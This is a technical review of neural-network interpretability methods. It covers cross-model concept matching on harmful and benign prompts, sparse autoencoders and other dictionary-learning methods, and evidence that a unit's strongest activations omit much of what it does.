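To find which concepts two models share, a researcher has to match the concepts one by one. Rumbelow uses a round trip based on the exemplars' prompts to match regions found by Exemplar Partitioning.

1. Take a region in model A and find its exemplar's prompt.
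2. Run the prompt through model B and see which region its activation falls in.
3. Take the prompt of that region's exemplar and run it through model A.
4. Count a match if its activation falls in the region from step 1.

Suppose the first prompt asks for a poem about rain, and model B puts it in a region whose exemplar prompt asks for a song about snow. The regions match if model A groups the song with the rain poem, but not if it keeps songs and poems apart. Checking the song prompt in model A is important because every activation in model B has a nearest region, however poor the fit, so model B will always assign the first prompt to some region.

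Rumbelow used the test to study instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. She compared Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B before and after tuning, using 1,176 harmful requests from five public collections and 1,176 benign ones from a sixth. She took each prompt's profile from its final token. The method built the regions without using the harmful and benign labels, and Rumbelow then called a region "harmful" or "benign" if all its prompts were of that kind.

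Before tuning, between 2% and 23% of the harmful prompts fell in harmful regions in Gemma, depending on the layer. In Llama the share was 23% to 53% in layers 10 to 14 and 18% in the last layer. After tuning, it reached 99% in Gemma and 100% in Llama at the layers that separated the prompts best. The two models had almost the same number of regions at those layers, but they had divided the prompts quite differently:

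| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful regions | 37 | 91 |
| Average prompts per harmful region | 31.5 | 12.9 |
| Benign regions | 119 | 68 |
| Average prompts per benign region | 9.6 | 17.2 |

Gemma makes finer distinctions among benign requests and Llama among harmful ones. CKA would have combined all this into one number.

Having more regions makes it easier for a region to be purely harmful, and Rumbelow found that the two are correlated (r = 0.78). But tuning also made a difference when the number of regions was similar. One layer of the untuned Llama had 59 regions, with 38% of harmful prompts in purely harmful ones, while a layer of the tuned version had 65 regions and 87%. Wording could also explain the separation, since the harmful and benign prompts came from different collections. When Rumbelow clustered the prompts by their words and word pairs alone, only 27% of the harmful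 ones landed in purely harmful clusters. This control is useful, but it wouldn't catch differences in style that word counts miss. Benign prompts written in the same style as the harmful ones would be a stronger test.

The round trips suggest that tuning made the two models' harmful regions more alike. Averaged over all pairs of layers, the share of Gemma's harmful regions that matched a region in Llama rose from 19% to 44%. For all regions, the share fell slightly, from 34.5% to 32.4%, so tuning did not make the models more similar overall.

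At the best-separated layers, 25 of Gemma's 37 harmful regions matched regions in Llama. To estimate how many would match by chance, Rumbelow kept both sets of regions but randomly re-paired the prompts between the models. Across 2,000 shuffles, the average was 2.89 matches and the maximum was 11. By a rough calculation, shuffling harmful prompts only among themselves would give about four matches. The models therefore seem to agree on kinds of harmful request, as well as on the separation between harmful and benign prompts.

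The shuffle does not rule out two other explanations. Prompts on the same topic share words, so even clusters based on word counts might complete many round trips with Gemma. Prompt order may also contribute, because the earliest prompts are likely to be exemplars in both models if both builds read the prompts in the same order. A round trip always succeeds when the prompt is an exemplar in both. Building one of the dictionaries from reordered prompts would show how many of the 25 matches depend on prompt order.

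A shared region also doesn't guarantee shared behaviour. The tuned models complied with some of the harmful requests, and nearly all of those requests (32 of 34 for Gemma and 75 of 78 for Llama) were still in harmful regions. Llama answered 68 prompts that Gemma refused, and all 68 were in harmful regions in Llama.

Other researchers match learned directions instead of regions. Some train a sparse autoencoder on each model and pair the directions whose activations correlate. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid this pairing step by learning a single dictionary for two models at once. Researchers first applied them to a base model and its fine-tuned version, and in 2026 Jiralerspong and Bricken extended them to models with different architectures.

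## Decomposing activations into a dictionary of directions

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders are forms of dictionary learning, which treats each activation profile as a sum of directions. This suits inputs with several properties at once, such as a photograph of stripes, legs and grass. If a layer represents twenty such properties, each either present or absent, they can combine in about a million ways. Clustering would need a separate group for every combination, and most groups would be empty. A dictionary needs only twenty directions, and it can describe combinations that never occurred in the data. It could also help in early layers, where an image with a unique mix of low-level features has no near neighbours to cluster with.

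Superposition, in which a layer has more features than units, is another reason to look for directions. If only a few features are active at a time, it may still be possible to work out which ones produced a given profile. Both arguments rely on features simply adding up, but clustering doesn't.

### One problem, four constraints

Let A be the activation table, with one row per input and one column per unit. Dictionary learning looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

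A ≈ ZD

Each row of the dictionary D is a direction in activation space. Each row of Z is the code of one input, which lists how much of each direction the input contains. The aim is to minimize the total squared error, ‖A − ZD‖². Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several methods of finding concepts in image networks solve this problem and differ only in the constraints they impose.

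| Constraint | Method | How it describes an input |
|---|---|---|
| Each row of Z has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | K-means | As a copy of one centroid |
| The directions in D are at right angles | Principal component analysis (PCA) | As a sum of all the directions, some in negative amounts |
| Z and D have no negative entries | Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | As a sum of parts, with nothing subtracted |
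| Each row of Z has at most K non-zero entries | Sparse coding | As a sum of a few directions |

Clustering, in the first row of the table, is an extreme case of dictionary learning. If every input has exactly one concept, at full strength, the best direction for a group of inputs is their mean, which is where k-means places the group's centre. A sparse autoencoder belongs in the last row, but it also requires that a small network compute Z from A.

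### Zebras as a cluster and as a sum

K-means with four clusters puts the three zebras together and leaves the shirt, the table and the lawn on their own. It replaces zebra A, whose profile is (0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1), with the zebra centroid:

1 × zebra = (0.67, 0.63, 0.57, 0.13)

A dictionary of parts could instead have three directions: stripes (1, 0, 0, 0), legs (0, 1, 0, 0) and grass with a little sky (0, 0, 1, 0.4). The closest sum to zebra A is then

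0.7 × stripes + 0.6 × legs + 0.47 × grass = (0.70, 0.60, 0.47, 0.19)

Both dictionaries have a total squared error of 0.027 over the six images, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either. They differ more on new images. A striped shirt lying on a lawn, with the profile (1, 0, 1, 0.4), is exactly one part stripes and one part grass. The zebra centroid is the nearest of the four, so k-means would put the shirt with the zebras.

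But the dictionary of parts has no entry for "zebra". A researcher would have to notice that stripes, legs and grass are often active together, which is no easier than noticing it in the original table.

If the dictionary had room for a fourth direction, it could learn a zebra entry. Pointing that direction at the zebra centroid would lower the total error slightly, to 0.024, and each zebra would need one active entry instead of three. A method that rewards short codes would therefore favour it. The stripes entry would then be zero for every zebra, although zebras are striped. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect as absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one, and warns against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent.

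### What each constraint costs

Fel and colleagues compared k-means, PCA and NMF on the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes. They left sparse autoencoders out of this comparison. The results for ResNet50 were as follows:

| | PCA | NMF | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Share of code entries that are zero | 0 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
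| Change in concepts between subsets of the images | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

PCA has the lowest reconstruction error for a given number of directions, as Eckart and Young proved in 1936. But it finds directions along which the data vary, so it can miss a concept that every image shares, such as a dog's head among pictures of dogs. It can also produce negative activations, which are impossible in a layer whose activation function sets negative values to zero.

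Fel and colleagues favour NMF as a compromise. It reconstructs the activations almost as well as PCA, and its concepts change much less than PCA's between subsets of the images. K-means is better still on sparsity and stability, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who cares mainly about those. All three have large reconstruction errors, and even PCA's relative error is above one half.

### CRAFT

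An earlier method by many of the same researchers applies NMF to one class of images at a time. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, describe these steps:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut crops from them, enlarge the crops to the network's input size, and record one layer's activations, averaged over positions.
3. Factorise the activations into non-negative tables Z and D, with far fewer directions than the layer has units.
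4. Name each direction by looking at the crops with the highest values for it.

For the class "chain saw", the directions seemed to represent the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. One crop can contain several of these. ACE, an older method by Ghorbani and colleagues, clusters image segments with k-means, so each segment can belong to only one concept.

Vegetation may help to reconstruct the activations without affecting the classification. To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies each entry of a code by a random number mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs them through the rest of the network. If Y is the resulting score for the class, the importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

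Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all multipliers except mᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when only mᵢ can change. If the score were 3m₁ + m₂, the first concept would have an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1. A concept that doesn't affect the score has an index of 0.

CRAFT can also break down a concept whose crops appear to show a mix of different things. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest values for that concept and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. This can help because training makes the activations of all images in a class similar in the last layers, which blends their concepts.

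In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers, which are common in pictures of people using shovels.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped people predict a network's decisions on new images. The figures below are average accuracies over three sessions. The heatmap methods mark the pixels that influenced a decision.

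| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Kind of leaf | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Best heatmap method for each task | 82% | 85% | 60% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT | 94% | 86% | 52% |

CRAFT helped participants a great deal with the husky classifier, which had a bias they could discover. It was barely better than the best heatmaps on leaves, and on foxes people did better with no explanation. CRAFT also shows where each concept appears in an image, which ACE doesn't, but it beat ACE on all three tasks even without those maps. The two methods divide images differently, so CRAFT's advantage may not come from NMF alone.

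In a separate test, people saw five crops and had to pick the one that came from a different concept. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% by chance. Breaking concepts into sub-concepts raised these figures to 75% and 67%, although the experts' improvement was not statistically significant.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

CRAFT finds fewer directions than a layer has units, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually finds many more. With 512 units and 4,096 directions, infinitely many codes can rebuild the same profile, so the SAE has to favour codes in which most entries are zero.

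The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns a profile x into a code. For each feature i, it computes

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where the weights wᵢ and the bias bᵢ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the profile from the feature directions dᵢ and a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

The network under study stays frozen while the SAE trains on its activations. In the original design, training minimises

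‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large codes, with λ setting the balance. The directions need a fixed length. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making every direction ten times longer and every zᵢ ten times smaller, without making the code any sparser.

An encoder can undo the superposition in the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, recovering the values of five features from two numbers. Suppose one feature is active with value 1, each wᵢ is 1.45 times its feature's direction, and each bias is −0.45. The active feature then gets 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. The false readings of 0.31 on its two neighbours become 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45, or about 0. The other two features come out negative, so ReLU sets them to 0.

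This works only if the features seldom occur together. If we number them around the pentagon, features 1 and 3 at full strength add to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, which lies between them. The encoder then outputs feature 2 alone. No other method could do better from this profile, because feature 2 at a strength of 0.62 produces the same profile.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for preferring an SAE to more thorough search methods. First, an SAE can handle billions of profiles. Second, its encoder is only about as powerful as a layer of the language model, and a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

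Training can also leave an SAE with "dead" features, which never activate. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these so that they respond to profiles the SAE reconstructs badly.

### TopK, JumpReLU and other variants

The penalty on large codes also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. If a profile contains one feature at strength 1, the SAE minimises (1 − z)² + λz, where z is the feature's code, and the best value of z is 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the code is 0.9 instead of 1. Later designs avoid this shrinkage by using other ways to control which features are active.

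- **TopK** keeps a fixed number of the largest values. With K = 2, it keeps 0.9 and 0.5.
- **BatchTopK** sets the total for a whole batch, so one input can use three features and another only one.
- **JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each feature and leaves values above it unchanged. With every threshold at 0.15, it keeps 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.
- **Gated SAEs** decide separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is.

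The right number of active features is hard to know in advance, and a wrong guess can leave most features unrecovered. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50.

### Naming the features

An SAE produces numbered directions, called features, which still need names. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives two ways to interpret a feature: find the inputs that activate it most, or change it and see what the model does. The first is more common, and researchers also use it for single units. In both cases, a name that fits the strongest activations may not fit the weak ones.

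In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe each feature from text samples that activate it. They scored each description with the prediction test that Bills and colleagues had developed for units. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

### The founding results

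Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In the early layers of the residual stream, the SAE features scored much higher than single units, random directions, principal components or the directions found by independent component analysis (ICA). But by layer 4 they scored about the same as the ICA directions, and in the final layer they scored hardly better than any of the alternatives. The researchers suggest that late features may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the describing model didn't see.

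Dictionary features scored higher than single units but still had plenty of room for improvement. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.55 was for the letter W and words that begin with it. The one that scored −0.11 was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", which is vague enough to fit most sentences.

Some features were easy to interpret. One fired almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. It didn't fire on every apostrophe because other features covered those in words like "we'll" and "don't", a pattern known as feature splitting.

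Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether a few features controlled a particular behaviour. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice hands over a snack, the model should predict "Bob" as the recipient. They ran a second version with Vanessa in Bob's place, and copied the values of selected features from that run into the first. If the two runs give feature i the values zᵢ and z′ᵢ, the edited profile is

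x′ = x + Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ

This formula changes the selected features and leaves the part of the profile that the SAE fails to reconstruct unchanged. Moving the model's predictions a given distance towards those of the Vanessa run took fewer SAE features than principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity seems to explain the difference. These results are better evidence than the description scores because they concern the model's behaviour.

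In the same year, Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation profiles, and examined a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. They argued that the typical feature is interpretable, and that the features explain a non-trivial part of what the layer does. They took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

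Bricken and colleagues had also tried to build a model that wouldn't need a dictionary, by allowing very few neurons to be active at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. The researchers explain why with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for either A or B, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition.

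Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). They trained three SAEs on the middle of the residual stream, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million live features.

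One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues also picked four features because they were easy to interpret, and had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each. It judged the strong activations highly consistent with the features' names. The results were good evidence that the method could find recognisable concepts in a large model, but the dictionary left up to a third of the variance in the activations unexplained.

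### SAEs in 2025 and 2026

In their October 2026 survey of 138 studies of SAEs in language processing, Lamsiyah and colleagues are cautious about what the studies have established. An SAE feature may predict a text's sentiment, or let researchers change the sentiment of the model's output, without being what the model uses to judge sentiment, so each of these three claims needs its own test.

When researchers already know what they are looking for, simpler methods often match or beat SAEs. One benchmark measured how well different methods could make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A direction computed directly from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation on SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap. In text classification, some studies found that SAE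 features beat raw activations, but in another study the advantage shrank once researchers added stronger baselines that used raw activations.

Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a classifier trained on raw activations when the target is known. They see more value in an SAE for exploration, when researchers want a reusable set of features and don't yet have a list of concepts to test. That seems right, and layer-wide concept discovery requires this kind of exploration.

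Claims about how a model works are harder to support, even with a successful edit. The survey describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction combined two components. One tracked a concept but had no effect on the output, and the other affected the output but was normally inactive. Editing along the direction passed the concept's signal to the inactive component, which changed the answer by a route the model hadn't been using. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) questions whether SAEs beat random baselines at all, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) questions the benchmarks used to evaluate them.

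Researchers keep changing what a dictionary contains. Some SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones so that broad and specific features can coexist. Others replace single directions with multidimensional subspaces, or encourage features to change smoothly from one token to the next. Transcoders learn to predict a model component's output from its input, rather than reconstruct their own input.

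## What the strongest activations leave out

Researchers usually name units, concept vectors and sparse autoencoder features after the inputs that activate them most. Suppose a unit's top 100 images all show snow, but the unit also responds, a third as strongly, to thousands of dog images. Calling it a snow unit might leave out most of what it does or might sensibly ignore noise, depending on whether the weaker activations carry information that the rest of the network uses.

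### One unit, three meanings

Top examples depend on the dataset as well as on the unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and novels. They used the final layer's 768-unit profile for the token that represents the whole sentence.

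On Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were questions about the meaning of particular songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these lists alone would have looked like good evidence of what the unit detects.

To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained a unit's top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets and in 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Random directions in activation space produced patterns about as often as units did, in 82% of sets. Bau and colleagues had found units in vision networks easier to interpret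 than random combinations of units, but the units in BERT's final layer had no such advantage here.

A random direction can have a pattern because BERT gives similar sentences similar profiles, and each of the four collections occupies its own part of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to one another and to have something in common, but this doesn't show that the direction represents what they share.

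Differences between annotators and a few unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. The number of patterns annotators saw per set ranged from 0.56 to 1.6. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 units. Removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a consistent meaning by using the whole range of activations. For each unit, they sorted a collection's sentences into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common words occurred in each group. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. For about 1.6% of pairs, it moved steadily in the same direction in all four collections, compared with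 about 0.06% if the collections were unrelated.

On Quora, the word "quick" becomes steadily rarer as the activation of unit 275 rises. A list of top examples couldn't reveal this trend because those examples don't contain the word.

One remedy is to draw the examples from more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws them from the Pile, and each set of top examples it studied came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets. It also focuses on units that predict one particular next token, which are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a unit reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

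Mixing datasets also reveals a unit's different meanings only if they activate it about equally strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from two datasets in BERT and found that the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. If the datasets were merged, sentences from one would therefore often push the other's out of the top ten, and the second pattern would appear only among weaker activations.

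### Labelling each range separately

The simplest way to see what a unit responds to below its strongest activations is to sample images from that range. CLIP-Dissect sampled images at random from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for some of the units it had described best. The names fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed things only slightly related to the name, although colour names fitted better than object names.

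Some of this is inevitable because ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class among 50,000, or 0.1%. Even for a perfect detector of one dog breed, that breed would fill only the top 0.1% of images, and the rest of the top 5% would be images of other things. Those images might barely activate the unit, so sampling by rank can make a very specific unit appear to respond to a mix of things.

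La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide the activations by value instead of rank, and label each range. Their method builds on work by Mu and Andreas, who extended Network Dissection from single labels to logical formulas such as "(road OR car) AND NOT sky". Like Network Dissection, the earlier method explained only the top 0.5% of activations. The new one works as follows:

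1. Collect a unit's non-zero activations at every position of every image, and divide them into five ranges with k-means.
2. For each range, mark the image positions where the activation falls inside it.
3. Score every label by the intersection over union of its pixels and the marked positions, and keep the best ten.
4. Extend these with a second label, using OR, AND or AND NOT, and keep the best five formulas. Do the same for a third label.
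5. Report the best formula for each range.

Computing the exact score of every candidate takes more than an hour per unit, so the method first calculates an upper limit for each formula's score. Suppose a range covers 1,000 pixels. The label "road" covers 600 pixels and shares 200 with the range, while "car" covers 300 and shares 100. "Road OR car" can then share at most 300 pixels with the range. The formula covers at least 600 pixels, so the union is at least 1,000 + 600 − 300 = 1,300 pixels, and the score is at most 300/1,300, or about 0.23. If the search already has enough formulas with better scores, it can skip this one. La Rosa and colleagues also use the outlines of the labelled areas to tighten these limits. In their test, this cut the number of exact scores from about 40,000 per unit to 129, and the time to less than two minutes.

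They applied the method to the last layer of a ResNet18 trained to classify scenes, and also to untrained networks, where it returned vague formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey" for every range. The search returns these labels when activations are random, so a trained unit that gets one probably isn't detecting anything specific in that range.

| Range | Average score | Units with a default label | Predictions changed by masking the range |
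|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The lowest range has the best scores but the least meaningful labels, probably because broad colour labels easily overlap with the large areas where a unit is barely active. Scores from different ranges are therefore not comparable. The comparison with untrained networks is much more informative, and suggests that the lowest activations are mostly unspecific, as defenders of top examples would expect, but that the two ranges just below the peak nearly always have specific content.

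In a layer of another network, DenseNet161, activations can be negative. Values near zero fell in the middle range, and 95% of units had a default label for that range, compared with only 5% for the most negative range. A strongly negative activation can therefore be about as specific as a strongly positive one, but no list of top examples would include it.

Unit 455 of ResNet18 responded to streets in every activation range, in more specific settings as the activation rose, but Unit 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Mu and Andreas had judged 31% of units polysemantic from their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues put the figure at about 85% when they considered all five ranges, though they warn that this judgement is subjective. Describing each unit with five formulas instead of one also gives more chances to find an unrelated concept, so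 the rise overstates how much the highest activations leave out.

### A unit as a weighted sum of concepts

Five formulas with three labels each make up to fifteen concepts per unit, which is a lot to keep in mind. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe the whole range with one weighted sum. The predicted activation on image x is

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ P(cᵢ | x)

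where P(cᵢ | x) is the probability that concept cᵢ is present in the image and wᵢ is its weight. The probabilities come from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng first fit a sum over the whole vocabulary to the unit's activations on 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They then build a shorter sum one concept at a time. At each step, they try the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and add the one that improves the fit most. They stop at ten concepts, or earlier if another would help too little.

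The sum for unit 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If an image has a probability of 0.9 for "snowmobile" and 0.1 for "ski", these two terms contribute 2.76. The unit's highest activations come from snow scenes, but many of its lower ones come from images of dogs, which methods that use only the top examples miss.

Oikarinen and Weng treat snow and dogs as two distinct roles. They may be right, but the unit might have learned something about sledding that covers both, since dogs pull sleds. The sum also suggests a more modest interpretation of activation ranges, in which the label for a range describes what is common there. If dogs have a smaller weight than snowmobiles, a moderate activation could come from a clear picture of a dog or a faint suggestion of a snowmobile, and we couldn't tell which from the unit's value alone.

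Oikarinen and Weng tested the sums on 10,000 held-out images. For the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. The comparison favours the sums because each combines several concepts and was fitted to the whole range of activations, whereas the other methods give one concept for the strongest activations. But it still shows that a name based on the strongest activations predicts the rest poorly.

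A harder test replaces the unit's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the network's loss changes on each image. A perfect explanation scores 1, and replacing every activation with the unit's average scores 0. The sums scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02. Describing the whole range of activations is an improvement, but even the better descriptions capture very little of what these units contribute.

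### Ranges in language models

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue that the activation of a unit in a language model falls in different ranges for different concepts. They recorded activations on labelled texts, such as news articles about world affairs, sport, business or technology. Each unit's activations for a given label formed a roughly bell-shaped curve. In the units that responded most strongly, the curves for different labels had different centres and overlapped relatively little.

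They assign a concept c the range

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activations on texts about c, and τ sets the width. Suppose technology articles have a mean of 2, business articles have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. With τ = 1, the technology range runs from 1.5 to 2.5. It includes 68% of the technology articles and 16% of the business ones. With τ = 2, it includes 95% of the technology articles, but also half of the business ones.

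For one unit in Llama-3.2-3B, the clearest examples of technology articles were in the middle of the technology range, so a researcher who looked only at the strongest activations could miss them. Articles with activations near the technology mean were about microprocessors. Those at the upper end of the range mixed technology with business, in stories about pricing plans and company deals, and those at the lower end mixed it with sport and world news. The researchers chose this unit as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

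Labels overlapped more in units in the middle of the ranking, and most in the weakest units. They also overlapped in GPT-2's early layers, where separate curves appeared only from about the fifth or sixth layer. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) summarises findings that a unit's categories overlap across its activation range but its tokens become more alike as activation rises, which fits top-activation methods better.

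Haider and colleagues tested their ranges by trying to erase one concept from a model. They changed a unit's activation only when it fell inside the concept's range, and compared this with masking the whole unit. The narrower edit did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts, and up to 14 points less in Llama. This is useful for model editing, but a narrower edit should do less damage whether or not the ranges capture the concept. Showing that the ranges themselves explain the improvement would require comparing edits that suppress the target concept equally well.

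### Finding a shortcut in the middle of the range

Moderate activations can also expose a shortcut that a classifier has learned. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a network to recognise white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. To create a shortcut, they arranged the training images so that squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. Position matched shape in about 60% of these images.

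The six images that most activated the output unit for "square" were all large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. The researchers then picked six images at random from those that put the unit near zero. Three showed other shapes on the left, the side the network associated with squares. Only one of the squares was on the left. Six images are a very small sample, but they point to the network's use of position as a shortcut, which the top examples don't reveal.

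O'Mahony and colleagues turned this into a method for repairing classifiers. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, only 1% of the training images show blond men, so a network trained to recognise blond hair may rely on signs of gender. The researchers took the portraits for which an output unit's activation was near zero, removed those with disputed labels, and clustered the rest by their activation profiles in the layer below. One cluster contained people with hair between brown and blond, another contained oddities such as badly lit pictures, and the third contained blond people with short hair and other features that the network associated with men. The researchers then retrained the final layer on a more balanced selection of these images.

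The table below gives accuracy on the group each network classifies worst, such as blond men. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, with water birds usually placed over water. GEORGE is an earlier method that clusters all the images.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 68.4% | 47.8% |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Retrained on mid-range images | 87.8% | 85.5% |

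Average accuracy fell slightly on Waterbirds, from 98.1% to 97.3%, and more on CelebA, from 95.4% to 90.9%. When O'Mahony and colleagues clustered the profiles of all the CelebA images, they could not find the pattern because the majority groups obscured the rare ones. Whole profiles helped only after a single unit's moderate activations had narrowed the search.

These are good results, and they have a practical use that a better label doesn't. But they concern output units, where a value near zero means the image is close to the network's decision boundary for that class. A unit in a middle layer has no such boundary, so there is no obvious place in its range to look for confusing images.

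### Do the weaker activations affect the output?

Defenders of top examples can accept that moderate activations follow patterns but still doubt that they matter. A weak response to dogs may just be interference from superposition, and later layers may filter it out. Measuring how much each range of activations affects the network's output would help settle this.

Oikarinen and Weng did so for ResNet-50. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded what happened to every image in ImageNet's validation set. A unit's impact on an image is

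I = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

where ΔAcc is the accuracy with the unit minus the accuracy without it, and ΔL is the same difference in loss. Each is a fraction of the network's total over all images. Impact is positive when the unit helps. They then ranked the images by activation and added up the sizes of the impacts, ignoring their signs. The last column of this table divides the second by the first.

| Images, from the highest activation down | Share of the unit's total impact | Impact per image, relative to the average |
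|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 5.1 |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 3.1 |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 1.5 |

An image in the top 100 has nearly eight times the impact of an average one, but these images are so few that together they account for only 1.5% of the total. Top images account for more of the impact in later layers. The top 10% account for 39% of it in the last block, but only 12% in the first layer, where impact hardly depends on activation.

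The 98.5% figure can overstate how much of what a unit does lies outside its top 100 images, because the calculation ignores signs and so adds up noise that would otherwise mostly cancel. Suppose removing a unit raises the loss by 10 on each of its top 100 images, and raises or lowers it by 1, at random, on each of the other 49,900. The top images then account for 1,000 out of a total of 50,900, or 2%, although the unit does nothing useful on the other images.

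Setting a unit to zero is also a crude way to remove it. A unit with an activation of 0.4 on every image can't distinguish one image from another, but later layers have adapted to receiving 0.4. Changing that value to zero could disturb the network's answer on every image, and the measurement would count the disturbance as the unit's impact.

La Rosa and colleagues' masking results have similar problems. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, even though most of the labels for that range were no better than those of an untrained network. The ranges also contain different numbers of activations. Masking just the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions, as many as masking all of range 2, so the highest activations probably have the largest effect per activation.

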